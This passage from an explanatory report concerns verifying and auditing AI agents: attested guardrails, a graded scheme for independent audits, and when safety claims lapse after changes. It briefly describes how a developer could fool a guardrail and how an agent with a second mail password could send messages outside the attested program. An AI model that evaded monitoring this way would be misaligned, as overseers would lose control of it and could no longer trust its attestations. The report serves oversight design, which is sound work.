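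A valid statement shows that a particular guardrail ran when the agent produced a particular answer, but not that the guardrail made the right decision. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material, so an unsafe answer could easily come with a valid statement. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail to find ways to fool it, and a flaw in the attested code might let the private agent bypass it completely. The user also has to trust the company that runs the platform. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise such a statement as proof of safety.

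For the mail agent, attestation would support the claim about the running kernel if the customer rebuilt the program from the proved source and got the same fingerprint. But the signed statement covers only messages that the attested program handled. An agent with a second mail password could send a message from an unattested program, and every statement the customer received would still be valid.

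### Grading an outside audit

The customer could instead rely on an auditor, but "independent audit" can mean several things. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

- **Who controls the auditor?** The lowest grade is for self-review, and the highest is for an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays and who has enforceable access.
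- **What do the auditor and the agent share?** An auditor with the same language model and tools gets 0. One that shares no machine-learned component with the agent, and reads the data by an independent route, gets 3.
- **Who could have altered the evidence?** The agent's own account gets 0 and ordinary logs get 1. Signed records with an outside witness get 2, and records from attested software get 3.

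The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose a colleague audits the mail agent with another copy of the agent's own model and reads ordinary logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the audit gets 0. Hiring an outside firm that uses the same model raises the first grade to 2 but leaves the overall grade at 0. If the colleague instead switches to another company's model and tools, the grades become 1, 2 and 1, and the audit gets 1.

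The argument for using the lowest grade is that one weakness is enough to produce an undeserved clean report. An auditor under the team's control may sign anything, an auditor with the same model may have the same blind spots, and altered records can support any conclusion. If the grades were averaged, an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 1 even if it used the agent's own model and relied on the agent's own account.

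The main difficulty is that the three scales have no common unit. A 2 for control may not be worth the same as a 2 for evidence, and splitting one level into two would change some overall grades even if the audits stayed the same. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations, an internal team with a different model and attested records, graded 1, 3 and 3, finds and reports 51.6% of the faults in its worst category. An audit graded 2 on all three scales finds and reports 45.8%, although its overall grade is higher. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the share ranges from 0% to 51.6%. Multiplying the grades ranked audits slightly better in these calculations than taking the lowest.

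These percentages follow from values the researchers chose, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found, and not from measurements of real audits. Still, the calculations show that the lowest grade is a poor threshold for deciding whether to deploy an agent. It works better as a warning about where to improve, and the auditor should publish all three grades with it.

None of the grades shows whether the auditor examined the right thing. An excellent audit of the theorem q ≤ 3 would confirm a statement that does not limit messages. Likewise, a record can be impossible to alter and still cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to include a description of what it covers, separate from the grades.

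### When a claim lapses

A claim lapses when the team can no longer make it about the current system. It still applies to the old version and may also be true of the new one. Huang defines a deployment by its language model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and notes that changing any of them may change how the agent behaves. For an agent with a verified kernel, the list must also include the kernel, the compiler and the proof checker.

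| Change | Claims that lapse | What the team must rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Language model or prompt | Whole agent | Whole-agent tests, including attacks |
| Tools | Installed gate, whole agent | Inventory of routes and passwords, tests of delivery and refusal, whole-agent tests |
| Policy, such as a new limit of four messages | All four | Statement audit, proofs, build, installation tests, whole-agent tests |
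| Kernel code | All four | Proofs, axiom list, audit of changed definitions, adapter tests, installation tests, a sample of whole-agent tests |
| Compiler or runtime | Running kernel, installed gate, whole agent | Build, tests on extreme inputs, installation tests, a sample of whole-agent tests |
| Permissions, accounts or network rules | Installed gate, whole agent | Inventory, attempts to reach the mail server directly, affected whole-agent tests |
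| Proof checker, after a soundness fix | Model of the kernel, running kernel, installed gate | The same proofs, with the repaired version |

The first row is easy to overlook because the kernel's proof still holds after the language model changes. A company that advertises "a verified agent" may therefore forget that the claim about the whole agent has lapsed.

Some changes happen without the team's knowledge. For example, the mail company might shorten how long it remembers identifiers, which could let duplicates through. A list of events can't catch a change that nobody reports, so the claim also needs an expiry date, after which the team repeats the tests of outside services.

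When the seL4 developers change verified code in their operating-system kernel, they have to update its proof before they can make the same claim about the new version. The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires, as two examples in *seL4* show. Adding a system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Adding single-use permissions for replying to a message affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, or 17% of the original proof effort. The new permissions made false some facts about permissions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

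A small change to the mail kernel could have a similar effect. If approvals expired after an hour, the equation S(m) + A(m) = P(m) would no longer hold, because an approval could disappear without a send. The team would also need to count expired approvals and prove the new equation for every input. Such repairs may take much less work with coding agents, as the xv6 researchers report.

The team can keep the statement current by releasing the code, theorem statements, proofs, test results and completed claim form as one package. If a proof or required test fails, the form continues to name the previous release. A reviewer compares the new theorem statements with the old ones, even when every proof passes. Someone must also be responsible for the public wording, because the build won't detect outdated sentences on a website.
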